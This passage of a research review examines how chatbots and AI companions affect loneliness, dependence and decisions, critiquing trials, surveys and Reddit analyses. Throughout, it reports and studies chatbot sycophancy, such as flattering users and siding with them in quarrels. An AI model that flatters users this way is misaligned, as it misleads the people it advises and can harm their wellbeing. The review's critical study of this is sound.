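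Other features of the trial may have made its effects smaller than those of a real AI companion. Each conversation started afresh, so the chatbot could not refer to an earlier quarrel or learn what kind of praise the user liked. Memory tends to increase sycophancy, but it may add little to closeness over a few days. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some, the chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations; for others, it had a profile based on a questionnaire; and for the rest, it had no personal information.

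Repeated conversations affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. But the trial was designed to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed effects as small as those in the three-week trial. A chatbot also has much less to remember after five days than after a year.

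### The missing comparison with no chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues report the results for the group without a chatbot only in a supplement. Those results could add little to the two main findings, because the group had no assigned chatbot to compare with friends and did not fill in the weekly surveys that tracked the other groups' social lives.

It is therefore unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied or the neutral one made them more satisfied. A chatbot that sets out several points of view might help someone have a better conversation with a difficult sister. If so, people who never used a chatbot might be no more satisfied than those who used the sycophantic one.

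Research on other decisions shows that this comparison can change the conclusion. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided after talking to an ordinary chatbot, after talking to a more sycophantic one, or without a chatbot.

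The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were with no chatbot. Extra sycophancy weakened this effect but did not leave people significantly further apart than having no chatbot. Comparing only the two chatbots would have shown that sycophancy made people more extreme, but not that both groups may have been no worse off than people who received no advice.

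These tasks were mostly about money, forecasts and public policy, and did not involve participants' own quarrels. A chatbot can supply facts about an investment that the user lacks, but its information about a quarrel usually comes from only one side. The result therefore does not contradict Cheng's experiments, but it makes a no-chatbot group more important in studies of personal advice.

### Whether people prefer sycophancy

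In the last of Ibrahim's studies, 500 people talked briefly with each of the three chatbots, whose styles were not labelled, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

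Each conversation lasted only three turns, so the result reflects first impressions. The preference for sycophancy might fade with time, as much of the appeal of Kirk's warm chatbots did. But in the three-week trial, people continued to find the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and to feel better after talking to it.

Two other experiments suggest that people do not always want more agreement than chatbots already give them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and another 198 use one of them to get feedback on emails. One version was told to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and one to put accuracy before agreement. The fourth was the ordinary model. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the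 sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

Even the ordinary model was quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views in 71.7% of cases on one test, compared with 54.8% for the accurate version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. Only about 50 people used each version in each study, so the researchers could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann had a larger sample and found that participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

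These findings are consistent if people are used to a fairly agreeable chatbot and dislike one that agrees much less. Ibrahim's neutral chatbot and Cheng's disapproving replies were both less agreeable than a typical product, so the sycophantic alternative looked better by comparison. A company that made its chatbot franker might then lose some users' approval, but making it more flattering would not necessarily gain more. The preference could also depend on the subject. People may want a frank opinion on an email and a kind one on their divorce, but none of these experiments compared the two directly.

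### Following the advice

The effect of flattering advice also depends on whether people act on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a randomised trial with 2,302 UK adults. Most participants discussed a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of participants responded to a follow-up two to three weeks later.

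By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even for advice that an AI grader classed as high-stakes, the figure was above 60%. But people often follow advice after casual conversations too, since 59.5% of the hobby group said they had. Some of this advice must have been easy to take, such as a suggestion to try a new recipe.

People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight after the conversation than people who discussed a hobby, and there was no detectable difference between the groups at the follow-up. Those who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who did not, but this was equally true in the hobby group. People who are ready to make a change may both take advice and feel better for other reasons. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation could have helped or harmed people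 equally.

Giving the chatbot information about the user raised the share of participants who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and slightly improved well-being at the follow-up. The researchers did not vary sycophancy. An AI grader's overall sycophancy score did not predict whether people followed the advice, although flattery did in an unplanned analysis. People who are eager for approval could both draw out more flattery and take more advice, which would explain that link. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, so the trial tested safer advice than some users receive.

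Participants may have overstated how much of the advice they followed, because they reported this themselves. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment that measured a decision with money at stake. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed how much they chose to give. This result may not apply to decisions such as whether to apologise to a friend, because people may have firmer views about their own money than about a quarrel they have asked for help with.

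## The four-week OpenAI and MIT trial

Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set a daily minimum for chatbot use and let people continue for as long as they liked, whereas Kirk's and Ibrahim's teams decided how often people talked to a chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first reported the results in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. In their final analysis, the kind of chatbot people were given made no significant difference. People who chose to use it more ended the month worse off, but it is hard to tell whether the extra use caused this.

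### Nine groups and four outcomes

The 981 participants used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Written instructions made the neutral voice more professional and the engaging voice more expressive, which changed what ChatGPT said as well as how it sounded.

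The researchers also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people could talk about anything. Others received a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Combining the three formats with the three types of conversation gave nine groups of about 109 people each.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion report by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), states that the team recruited 2,539 people, so only 39% completed the study. The smallest group still had 99 people, so dropout probably did not differ greatly between the groups. But people who left because they became uneasy about the chatbot would be missing from every group.

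The team measured four outcomes with questionnaires. Higher scores mean more of the outcome.

| Outcome | What it covers | Scale | Average at first measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling lonely or isolated | 1–4 | 2.22 |
| Socialising | Engagement with family and friends | 0–5 | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence | Separation distress and a feeling of needing the chatbot | 1–5 | 1.45 |
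| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences | 1–5 | 1.20 |

The researchers first measured loneliness and socialising before the trial, but they first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of conversations. The starting scores therefore included any dependence that formed during that week. The average starting scores for dependence and problematic use were both near the bottom of the scale, so few participants can have been seriously dependent at that point.

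### How the results changed

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that among people who had spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those assigned to use either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to use text. These advantages shrank with heavier use. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones.

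The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effect of conversation format or type on the four outcomes, although the conditions did change how ChatGPT and its users talked to each other.

The first version's results partly depended on adjusting for time spent, but the assigned format affected that time. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Six minutes a day was therefore well above average for text but about average for the engaging voice, so people who spent that long in each group probably differed before the trial began. Adjusting for time compares such people with each other, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment and may explain some of the effects in the first version.

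The revised result is good evidence against large differences after a month of short conversations, but voice and topic could still have small effects. With about 327 people using each format, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for starting scores. Kirk's trial did find that a chatbot's manner affected separation distress, but it compared warm chatbots with deliberately cold ones.

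### The problem of self-chosen use

Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Both versions of the paper report that people who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. In the first version, they were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Phang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and the change in socialising, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

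Researchers randomly assigned each participant a chatbot, but participants chose how long to use it. The comparison between light and heavy users is therefore observational.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 100 people all start the month with a loneliness score of 2.2. Eighty of them use a chatbot for 5 minutes a day and finish at 2.2. The other 20 use it for 20 minutes a day and finish at 2.6. Adjusting for starting loneliness would not remove the gap, because everyone had the same score. There are at least three ways it could have arisen:

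- **Use causes loneliness.** Twenty people enjoy the chatbot so much that they stay in to talk to it, and they lose touch with their friends.
- **Loneliness causes use.** Twenty people fall out with their friends in the first week, feel lonely and turn to the chatbot for company.
- **A third factor causes both.** Twenty people lose their jobs. They miss their colleagues, and they also have more free time to spend chatting.

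Researchers who recorded only use and loneliness would get the same numbers in all three cases. The cases differ in what would have happened to the heavy users if something had changed.

| Explanation | Final loneliness if limited to 5 minutes a day | Daily minutes if they had not become lonelier |
|---|---|---|
| Use causes loneliness | 2.2 | 20 |
| Loneliness causes use | 2.6 | 5 |
| Job loss causes both | 2.6 | 20 |

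Limiting use would help only in the first case. The chatbot could even be helping the people who fell out with their friends. If their loneliness would have reached 2.8 without the longer conversations, heavy use lowered it by 0.2, but they would still look lonelier than the light users.

People who socialised less at the start of the trial used ChatGPT slightly more (correlation −0.09). Their socialising also tended to rise slightly by the end, probably because of regression to the mean. These tendencies alone would have made socialising rise slightly among heavy users, but it fell, so the fall must be due mostly to something else, such as the chatbot use itself, events during the month or traits that the socialising questionnaire did not measure.

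In the companion report, Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection, in about 399,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Most signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation probably tend to choose voice, so the data from ordinary use alone could have made voice look like the cause.

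Random assignment allows an indirect check on whether longer use is harmful. The engaging voice led people to talk for nearly two minutes a day longer than text did. If the extra time were very harmful, the engaging-voice group should have ended up worse off than the text group, but it was not significantly worse off. This test is weak because two minutes is a small difference and an expressive voice might have benefits that offset the harm. A stronger test would randomly assign how long people talk, or ask a random half of existing users to stop.

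Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The direction of causation is unclear here too. Trust may lead people to depend on a chatbot, or dependence may make them reluctant to doubt it.

### A small group of emotional users

In the other part of their report, Phang and colleagues analysed more than 3 million conversations from outside the trial. They concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time. To protect privacy, the automated classifiers processed the conversations and no researcher read them.

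The team followed about 6,000 heavy users, who had each been among the 1,000 most active users of the voice mode on at least one day. For most of the signs, the majority of these users showed them in less than 1% of their conversations or not at all. Only the top tenth of users for each sign showed it regularly, and a few people showed a given sign in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so the top tenth for seeking support were not necessarily the same people as the top tenth for expressing affection. Regular emotional use is probably rarer still among ChatGPT users in general, because this analysis covered only heavy users of voice.

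The classifiers make mistakes, but their results broadly agreed with what users reported. In November 2024, the team received 4,076 replies to a short survey, and a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend. Among the about 400 respondents who also had enough conversations in English, those who considered it a friend showed more signs of emotional use. People chose whether to answer the survey, so respondents may not represent users as a whole.

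The researchers also tracked heavy users for up to three months. For most, signs of emotional use stayed level or declined, but for a small group they increased. OpenAI did not know enough about these people's lives to tell whether ChatGPT had encouraged the increase or something else had happened to them.

This concentration makes an average result less reassuring. If 2% of the people in a trial became lonelier by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, average loneliness would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations, about a tenth of the smallest difference that Fang's trial could reliably detect. About 20 of its 981 participants could have become this much lonelier without changing the overall result. Phang and colleagues therefore recommend studying the heaviest users directly.

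When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total usage time, the highest tenths showed some of the expected problems: socialising fell, while dependence and problematic use rose. The largest share of the top tenth came from the group with an engaging voice and no set topic, the condition most like talking to a companion by choice. But the comparison between tenths has the same self-selection problem, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day.

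### Replika compared with word games

Over the four weeks, participants on average became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so neither change can be attributed to it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year might explain both changes. Phang and colleagues say they would include a group without a chatbot if they ran the trial again.

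Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included such a group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Both activities involved typing alone on a phone or computer, which makes the games a better comparison than doing nothing. The researchers checked daily screenshots, and people in both groups did their task an average of 6.6 days a week. Of the participants, 155 finished the study.

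The Replika group did not differ significantly from the word-game group in loneliness or in social health, which covers friendships, family relationships and a sense of belonging. But with about 78 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. To protect privacy, the researchers also asked people not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which limited the self-disclosure that might make a companion chatbot comforting or hard to give up.

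*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, in its two-week trial with first-year students, that texting a chatbot did not clearly reduce loneliness compared with keeping a journal. Neither trial gives much reason to expect a large average effect on loneliness, good or bad, within a few weeks.

People using Replika did report a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two (1.94 against 1.49). By day 21 the groups did not differ significantly. Replika may have increased the wish for company, or the games may have reduced it. It is also unclear whether a stronger wish is a good sign, because it could lead someone to ring a friend or leave them feeling worse. The finding could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared the groups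 on five measures at several points.

Guingrich and Graziano were particularly interested in anthropomorphism, and asked whether people attributed human qualities to Replika, such as consciousness or the ability to feel love. People who wanted more social contact at the start tended to see Replika as more human-like (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people did not. This suggests that loneliness and wanting company are different enough to measure separately.

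Participants who saw Replika as more human-like also said it had affected their social lives more, mostly for the better. The correlation between seeing it as human-like and reporting helpful effects was 0.61 after one week and 0.71 after three. In a mediation analysis, seeing it as human-like accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting social contact at the start and reporting a larger social effect.

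Seeing Replika as human may not have caused these effects. Anthropomorphism was unrelated to scores on the social health questionnaire, so the people who reported the greatest benefits did not have measurably better social lives. Some people in the word-game group also attributed human qualities to the games, and those who did so more tended to report larger social effects from them (a correlation of 0.33). Some people may simply give higher ratings to whatever a survey asks about. The researchers randomly assigned people to Replika or word games, but not how human-like Replika seemed to them, so self-selection is a problem here too.

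In a follow-up survey four weeks after the study, 62% of the word-game players who responded said they had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users who responded said they had kept chatting. Replika was therefore less habit-forming than the games for people who had not chosen it. The survey is weak evidence about rare cases of dependence, because only 65 Replika users responded. If Replika made one user in 50 dependent, there would be more than a one in four chance that a group of 65 included no dependent users.

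## Users followed for about a year

Heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial ended the month worse off, but the trial could not show whether their use rose before or after their lives got worse. Researchers who survey the same people over about a year can sometimes tell which came first. Participants in these studies still choose how much to use a chatbot, so the order of events is the main evidence about cause.

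### Putting use and loneliness in order

A cross-lagged model relates each of two things to the earlier value of the other. With one survey in January and another in May, it consists of two equations:

loneliness in May = a × loneliness in January + b × chatbot use in January

chatbot use in May = c × chatbot use in January + d × loneliness in January

The coefficients a and c describe how well people keep their place relative to others. They are usually large, because someone who is lonelier than most people in January tends to be lonelier than most in May. The cross-lagged coefficients describe how use predicts later loneliness (b) and how loneliness predicts later use (d). A positive b means that, of two people equally lonely in January, the heavier user tends to be lonelier in May. If d is also positive, there may be a vicious circle in which lonely people use a chatbot more and then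 become lonelier.

However, the model can show an effect where there is none if people differ in lasting ways. Suppose Ruth is shy, usually fairly lonely and fond of her chatbot, while Tom is outgoing and rarely uses one. Suppose also that chatbot use has no effect on either of them.

| | Usual loneliness | Daily use at both surveys | Loneliness in January | Loneliness in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
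| Ruth | 3.0 | 20 minutes | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Tom | 2.0 | 5 minutes | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Ruth is usually lonelier than Tom, but she had an unusually good January and he had an unusually bad one, so they got the same loneliness score. By May both were back to normal. The model treats them as equally lonely at the start, so if people like Ruth also use companions more than people like Tom, heavier use would appear to increase loneliness.

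A random-intercept cross-lagged model avoids this mistake by splitting every score into two parts:

score = the person's usual level + the deviation from it

The cross-lagged coefficients then link only the deviations. Ruth used her chatbot for 20 minutes a day at both surveys, so her use did not deviate and cannot predict anything. The model would show an effect only if people tended to become lonelier than usual *for them* after using a chatbot more than usual *for them*. Researchers need at least three surveys per person to estimate this. Even then, events such as a job loss could confound the result.

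The two parts cannot always be separated in practice. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes a short study with three surveys. Students who felt more supported by chatbots later reported more anxiety about social interaction, which in turn predicted more loneliness. But feeling supported also directly predicted less loneliness between the second and third surveys. The random-intercept version of the model did not converge, meaning the software could not settle on a set of estimates. The results therefore come from the ordinary model and could partly reflect lasting differences between anxious students and others.

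### Four surveys in four countries

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that half of the participants lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia, and that of the 2,149 who completed at least one of the four surveys, 979 completed all four and 466 completed three.

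Every four months, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes since the previous survey. These included regular social conversation and companionship, but also advice on life decisions, so asking ChatGPT whether to change jobs would count. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year.

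The researchers assessed loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated participants had felt from other people, and with a broader measure of their overall sense of social connection.

| Measure of loneliness | Predicted more chatbot use later | Was predicted by earlier chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Low social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

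On both measures of loneliness, lonelier people later used chatbots more for social purposes. Only the single-question measure gave any sign that this use made loneliness worse. The study is therefore better evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots than that the use makes them lonelier.

Dunn explains the difference in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. A sense of social connection is fairly stable and part of how people see themselves, so she would not expect a few months of chatbot use to change it. Feelings of isolation change more easily. Someone who starts spending some evenings with a chatbot may feel more isolated after a few months but still believe they have good friends.

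This is plausible, but a stable measure also makes a real effect harder to detect, because there is less change to explain. The non-significant result on the broader measure does not show that chatbots leave social connection intact. Finding a significant effect on isolation but not on connection does not establish that chatbot use affects isolation more. A single question is also more sensitive to a passing mood, so someone who is miserable on the day of the survey may remember all of the past four months as isolated.

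Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about drawing strong conclusions. They tested two measures of loneliness in two directions each, so they had at least four opportunities to find a link by chance.

The researchers took account of some events that could have affected both loneliness and chatbot use, including moving home, breaking up and becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that major life events did not predict greater chatbot use four months later. After a breakup, people felt less socially connected but did not use chatbots more. Such events are therefore less likely to explain the results, although a list of major events would miss a slow falling-out with a friend or worsening depression.

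If people turn to a chatbot within hours of feeling lonely, and any harm builds up over several weeks, surveys four months apart record only the end of the process. They would also miss short-term relief like that in De Freitas's experiments, so his results don't contradict these. Dunn similarly compares chatbots to potato chips, which are fine for a starving person with nothing else to eat but a poor replacement for meals.

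### Reddit posts before and after Replika

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* used public Reddit posts rather than surveys, which depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. The researchers found users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with people who had posted similar things at a similar rate. One comparison group came from forums about Amazon's and Google's voice assistants, and the other from forums about films and cute animals.

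The researchers estimated the effect with a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change among Replika users − change among comparison users

Comparing how much each group changed removes lasting differences between them. If Replika users always write more gloomily than film fans, that difference is present in both years and cancels out. The comparison also removes trends that affect everyone on Reddit. But it assumes that, without Replika, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

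An automated classifier estimated the share of each person's posts that expressed loneliness. The estimated share rose by 0.58 percentage points among Replika users relative to the voice-assistant group, and by 0.44 points relative to the other group. That is roughly one extra lonely-sounding post in every 170 to 230. For suicidal thoughts, the corresponding estimates were 0.95 and 0.61 points. The paper also gives the loneliness differences in relative terms, as 106% and 63%, which makes them sound much larger.

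The increase in loneliness is also mostly relative. Judging by the changes listed for each group, lonely language stayed almost level among Replika users while it declined in both comparison groups. Replika may have prevented a similar decline, or people may join a Replika forum during a bad year, when their loneliness would not have declined anyway. Suicidal language did increase among Replika users.

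The starting date creates two further problems. It is the date of a person's first post in a Replika forum, which may come long after they first used the app. In one post paraphrased in the paper, a user looks back on a year with their Replika. Some of that person's "before" posts could date from well into the relationship, which would tend to hide an effect. Someone might also post for the first time because something had gone wrong with the app.

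The other problem would tend to exaggerate an effect. The researchers analysed each person's entire Reddit history, and by definition nobody had posted in a Replika forum before the starting date. The later posts therefore include conversations about companionship, where people say they downloaded the app because they were lonely. Someone who had been lonely for years might write about it only after finding a forum where people discussed it.

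The comparison groups are better than none, but the study is stronger evidence that Replika users' language changed than that Replika changed it, because the starting date is uncertain and the subject changed. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* calls the work one of the first causal, long-term examinations of companions at scale. In the same article, the researcher Talayeh Aledavood suggests that an undemanding companion makes human relationships seem to require more effort, so that "over time, people stop reaching out". That explanation comes from the interviews. In the Reddit data, Replika users replied to others less often than the voice-assistant group but more often than the film and animal group.

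### Character.AI users a year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adults in the United States who had already chosen to use Character.AI, between September 2024 and September 2025. About 12 months later, they surveyed 439 of them again. Half of the original participants had used Character.AI for over a year before the first survey, so any effect of their first few months of use would already have been present by then.

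The team measured three kinds of engagement. Intensity combined the time people spent with chatbots and their responses to statements such as feeling out of touch after a while without them. The team identified companionship use from people's stated purposes and their descriptions of the relationship, and measured self-disclosure by how willing they were to share personal matters. Well-being was the average of six ratings, including life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 participants had stopped using chatbots, and the team scored their engagement as zero.

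People who used Character.AI more intensively at the first survey tended to use it more intensively at the second (β = 0.43). By then, they also used it more for companionship (β = 0.32) and were more willing to disclose personal matters (β = 0.28) than less intensive users who had started at similar levels on those measures. The paper describes this as engagement reinforcing itself.

These coefficients show that people who scored higher than others at the first survey tended to do so again at the second. They don't show that scores rose. If everybody halved their use, the heaviest users would still be the heaviest, and the coefficient for intensity would be just as large. Average engagement looks lower at the second survey. Average daily time fell from 2.69 to 2.24 on a six-step scale, where 2 means 10 to 30 minutes and 3 means 31 to 60. Average agreement with the statement about feeling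 out of touch fell from 3.54 to 2.72 out of 7. Heavy users may have been less likely to return, which would explain some of this decline.

However, among the 331 people who kept using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Some people may therefore have grown closer to their chatbots without using them more. An AI model sorted these descriptions, which were only a few keywords long.

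The researchers then tested how engagement was related to well-being at the second survey, adjusting for well-being at the first. The table gives standardised coefficients.

| Kind of engagement | First-survey engagement with second-survey engagement | Second-survey engagement with second-survey well-being | First-survey engagement with second-survey well-being, directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.03 (not significant) |
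| Companionship, from descriptions | 0.28 | −0.06 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Self-disclosure | 0.29 | −0.07 (p = 0.056) | −0.04 (not significant) |

Earlier engagement had no significant direct link with later well-being. The negative link ran through engagement at the second survey. For intensity, its size is the product of the two steps:

0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

People whose use had been one standard deviation more intensive were about 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being a year later through continued use. The corresponding link for companionship was not significant when based on people's stated purposes instead of their descriptions.

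According to the paper's subtitle, sustained AI companionship "predicts" lower well-being, but the second step compares answers from the same survey. Even after the adjustment for earlier well-being, a divorce between the two surveys, for example, could explain both heavy use and unhappiness. With only two surveys, the researchers also could not separate lasting differences between people from changes within a person.

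Early use may still have lowered well-being, despite the lack of a direct link. If early use leads to later use, and later use lowers well-being, adjusting for later use removes part of early use's effect. In a further check, the researchers replaced engagement at the second survey with a weighted mix of engagement at both surveys. The association with well-being remained negative but weakened as they gave the first survey more weight. This would happen if current use mattered most, but also if unhappiness were driving current use.

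The other serious weakness is that 63% of the participants did not return. Most of them had left Prolific, the recruitment website, so they had not necessarily tired of the study or the chatbot. But the odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation of intensity at the first survey, and people with higher well-being were also less likely to return. The study therefore lost many of the heavy, contented users who would have weakened the negative link, along with any heavy users whose well-being had since fallen sharply. The researchers applied a statistical correction based on each person's estimated chance of returning, but this cannot show what happened to those who left.

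*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2026), an earlier survey by the same group, covered 1,131 Character.AI users at one point in time. Those who named companionship as their main purpose scored about half a point lower on the seven-point well-being scale than others who used the chatbots as intensively. But people who used the chatbots more intensively had higher well-being, the opposite of the link in the year-long study. The two analyses adjusted for different things, and the loss of heavy, contented users from the year-long study may also have contributed to the difference.

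In the paper's analysis, intensive use was associated with higher well-being on average, and the association was slightly stronger among people with small social networks. This contradicts Stanford HAI's summary, which links intense use to lower well-being in that group. Companionship use was associated with lower well-being, regardless of network size. People with few close contacts were somewhat more likely to want companionship from a chatbot, but there was no sign that it made up for the lack of human company.

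### Whether chatbots take time away from people

Social displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with other people, would explain how a chatbot that comforts people each evening could leave them worse off over the year. Zhang and colleagues add that the harm could spread to users' friends and families, who lose company too.

The researchers tested this by asking at the second survey how much time a day participants spent with other people in person. Those who were one standard deviation higher in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives the displacement path:

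−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Judging by the published statistics for the six ratings, one standard deviation of well-being was about 1.4 points, so the path is very small, roughly 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. The results for companionship use and self-disclosure were almost identical.

Lower in-person interaction accounted for somewhat less than a third of the association between engagement and well-being, so the figures do not support the abstract's claim that it "mainly explained" the link. After the researchers adjusted for in-person time, the remaining coefficient for intensity was −0.06, which was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.074) but was still more than twice as large as the displacement path. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the remaining coefficient was −0.11, which was significant, and the displacement path accounted for only about a sixth of the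 total.

The team measured in-person time with people only once, so it is also unclear whether chatbots had displaced any of it. A night-shift worker who lives alone may have spent an hour a day with other people both before and after discovering Character.AI. In the data, he would look the same as someone whose time with friends had dropped from three hours a day to one. The equation for in-person time also did not adjust for earlier well-being, so long-standing depression could have made people both avoid company and talk to chatbots. The question left out phone calls and messages, which might have replaced some of the in-person time or declined along with it.

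Trials lasting a few weeks give little support to the idea that chatbots displace time with other people. Ibrahim's trial found no difference in time spent with others, though both groups had a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano found no difference in social health between people who used Replika and people who played word games. Heavier users in the OpenAI and MIT trial did come to socialise less, but they chose how much to use the chatbot. Sessions in all these trials were short, so they could easily have taken time from activities such as watching television instead of from other people.

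Chatbots may also lead to some human contact. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used an AI to prepare for it, and the other half used the AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Several people whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed for the Reddit study had also used a companion to rehearse conversations. A questionnaire that measures only minutes of use cannot distinguish people who use a chatbot to rehearse a conversation with a friend from people who talk to it instead of the friend.

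Researchers who look for displacement also need a comparison group, because people were already talking to each other less before companion chatbots became common. The same article reports that Pfeifer and Mehl analysed audio recordings from more than 2,000 people. From 2005 to 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, a total decline of 28%. If a companion user starts spending less time talking to people, some of the change may be part of this longer trend.

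### Motives and problematic use

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) looked at who develops problematic use by returning to people who had taken part in a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues in the summer of 2024. In that experiment, 89 people talked to an assigned chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Pi, for at least 10 minutes a day about matters such as stress and personal struggles. Another 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The assigned users became more attached to their chatbots and saw them as more empathetic, but neither group reported greater dependence.

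A year later, 114 of the 149 completed another survey. The original groups did not differ significantly in problematic use, dependence, social connectedness or loneliness. The assigned users were somewhat lonelier, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The result is still useful evidence that five weeks of emotional conversations did not lead most people to heavy dependence.

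At the end of the 2024 experiment, participants rated four motives for using AI: escaping from problems, having company, being entertained and getting things done. When the researchers combined the groups, higher ratings for each motive predicted more problematic use a year later. People one standard deviation higher in overall motivation scored 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale of problematic use. The coefficients for individual motives ranged from 0.33 for company to 0.20 for getting things done, but the sample was too small to show that one motive mattered more than another.

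Problematic use in 2025 was almost unrelated to loneliness in 2024 (a correlation of 0.03) but moderately related to loneliness in 2025 (0.29). Folk and Dunn's finding that loneliness predicts more social use therefore may not extend to use that people find hard to control. The 2025 correlation does not show whether loneliness or problematic use came first.

Suh and colleagues conclude that why people use AI matters more than how often they use it. In a mediation analysis, using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 60% of the link between overall motivation and problematic use, while frequency accounted for 18%. Even among people who mainly wanted to get things done, emotional use accounted for most of the link.

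This comparison probably favours emotional use, because the two questionnaires overlap. The adapted problematic-use scale covers turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to using it to manage feelings. Someone who agrees with one statement is likely to agree with the other, even if their use causes no trouble. Participants also answered both questionnaires in the same survey.

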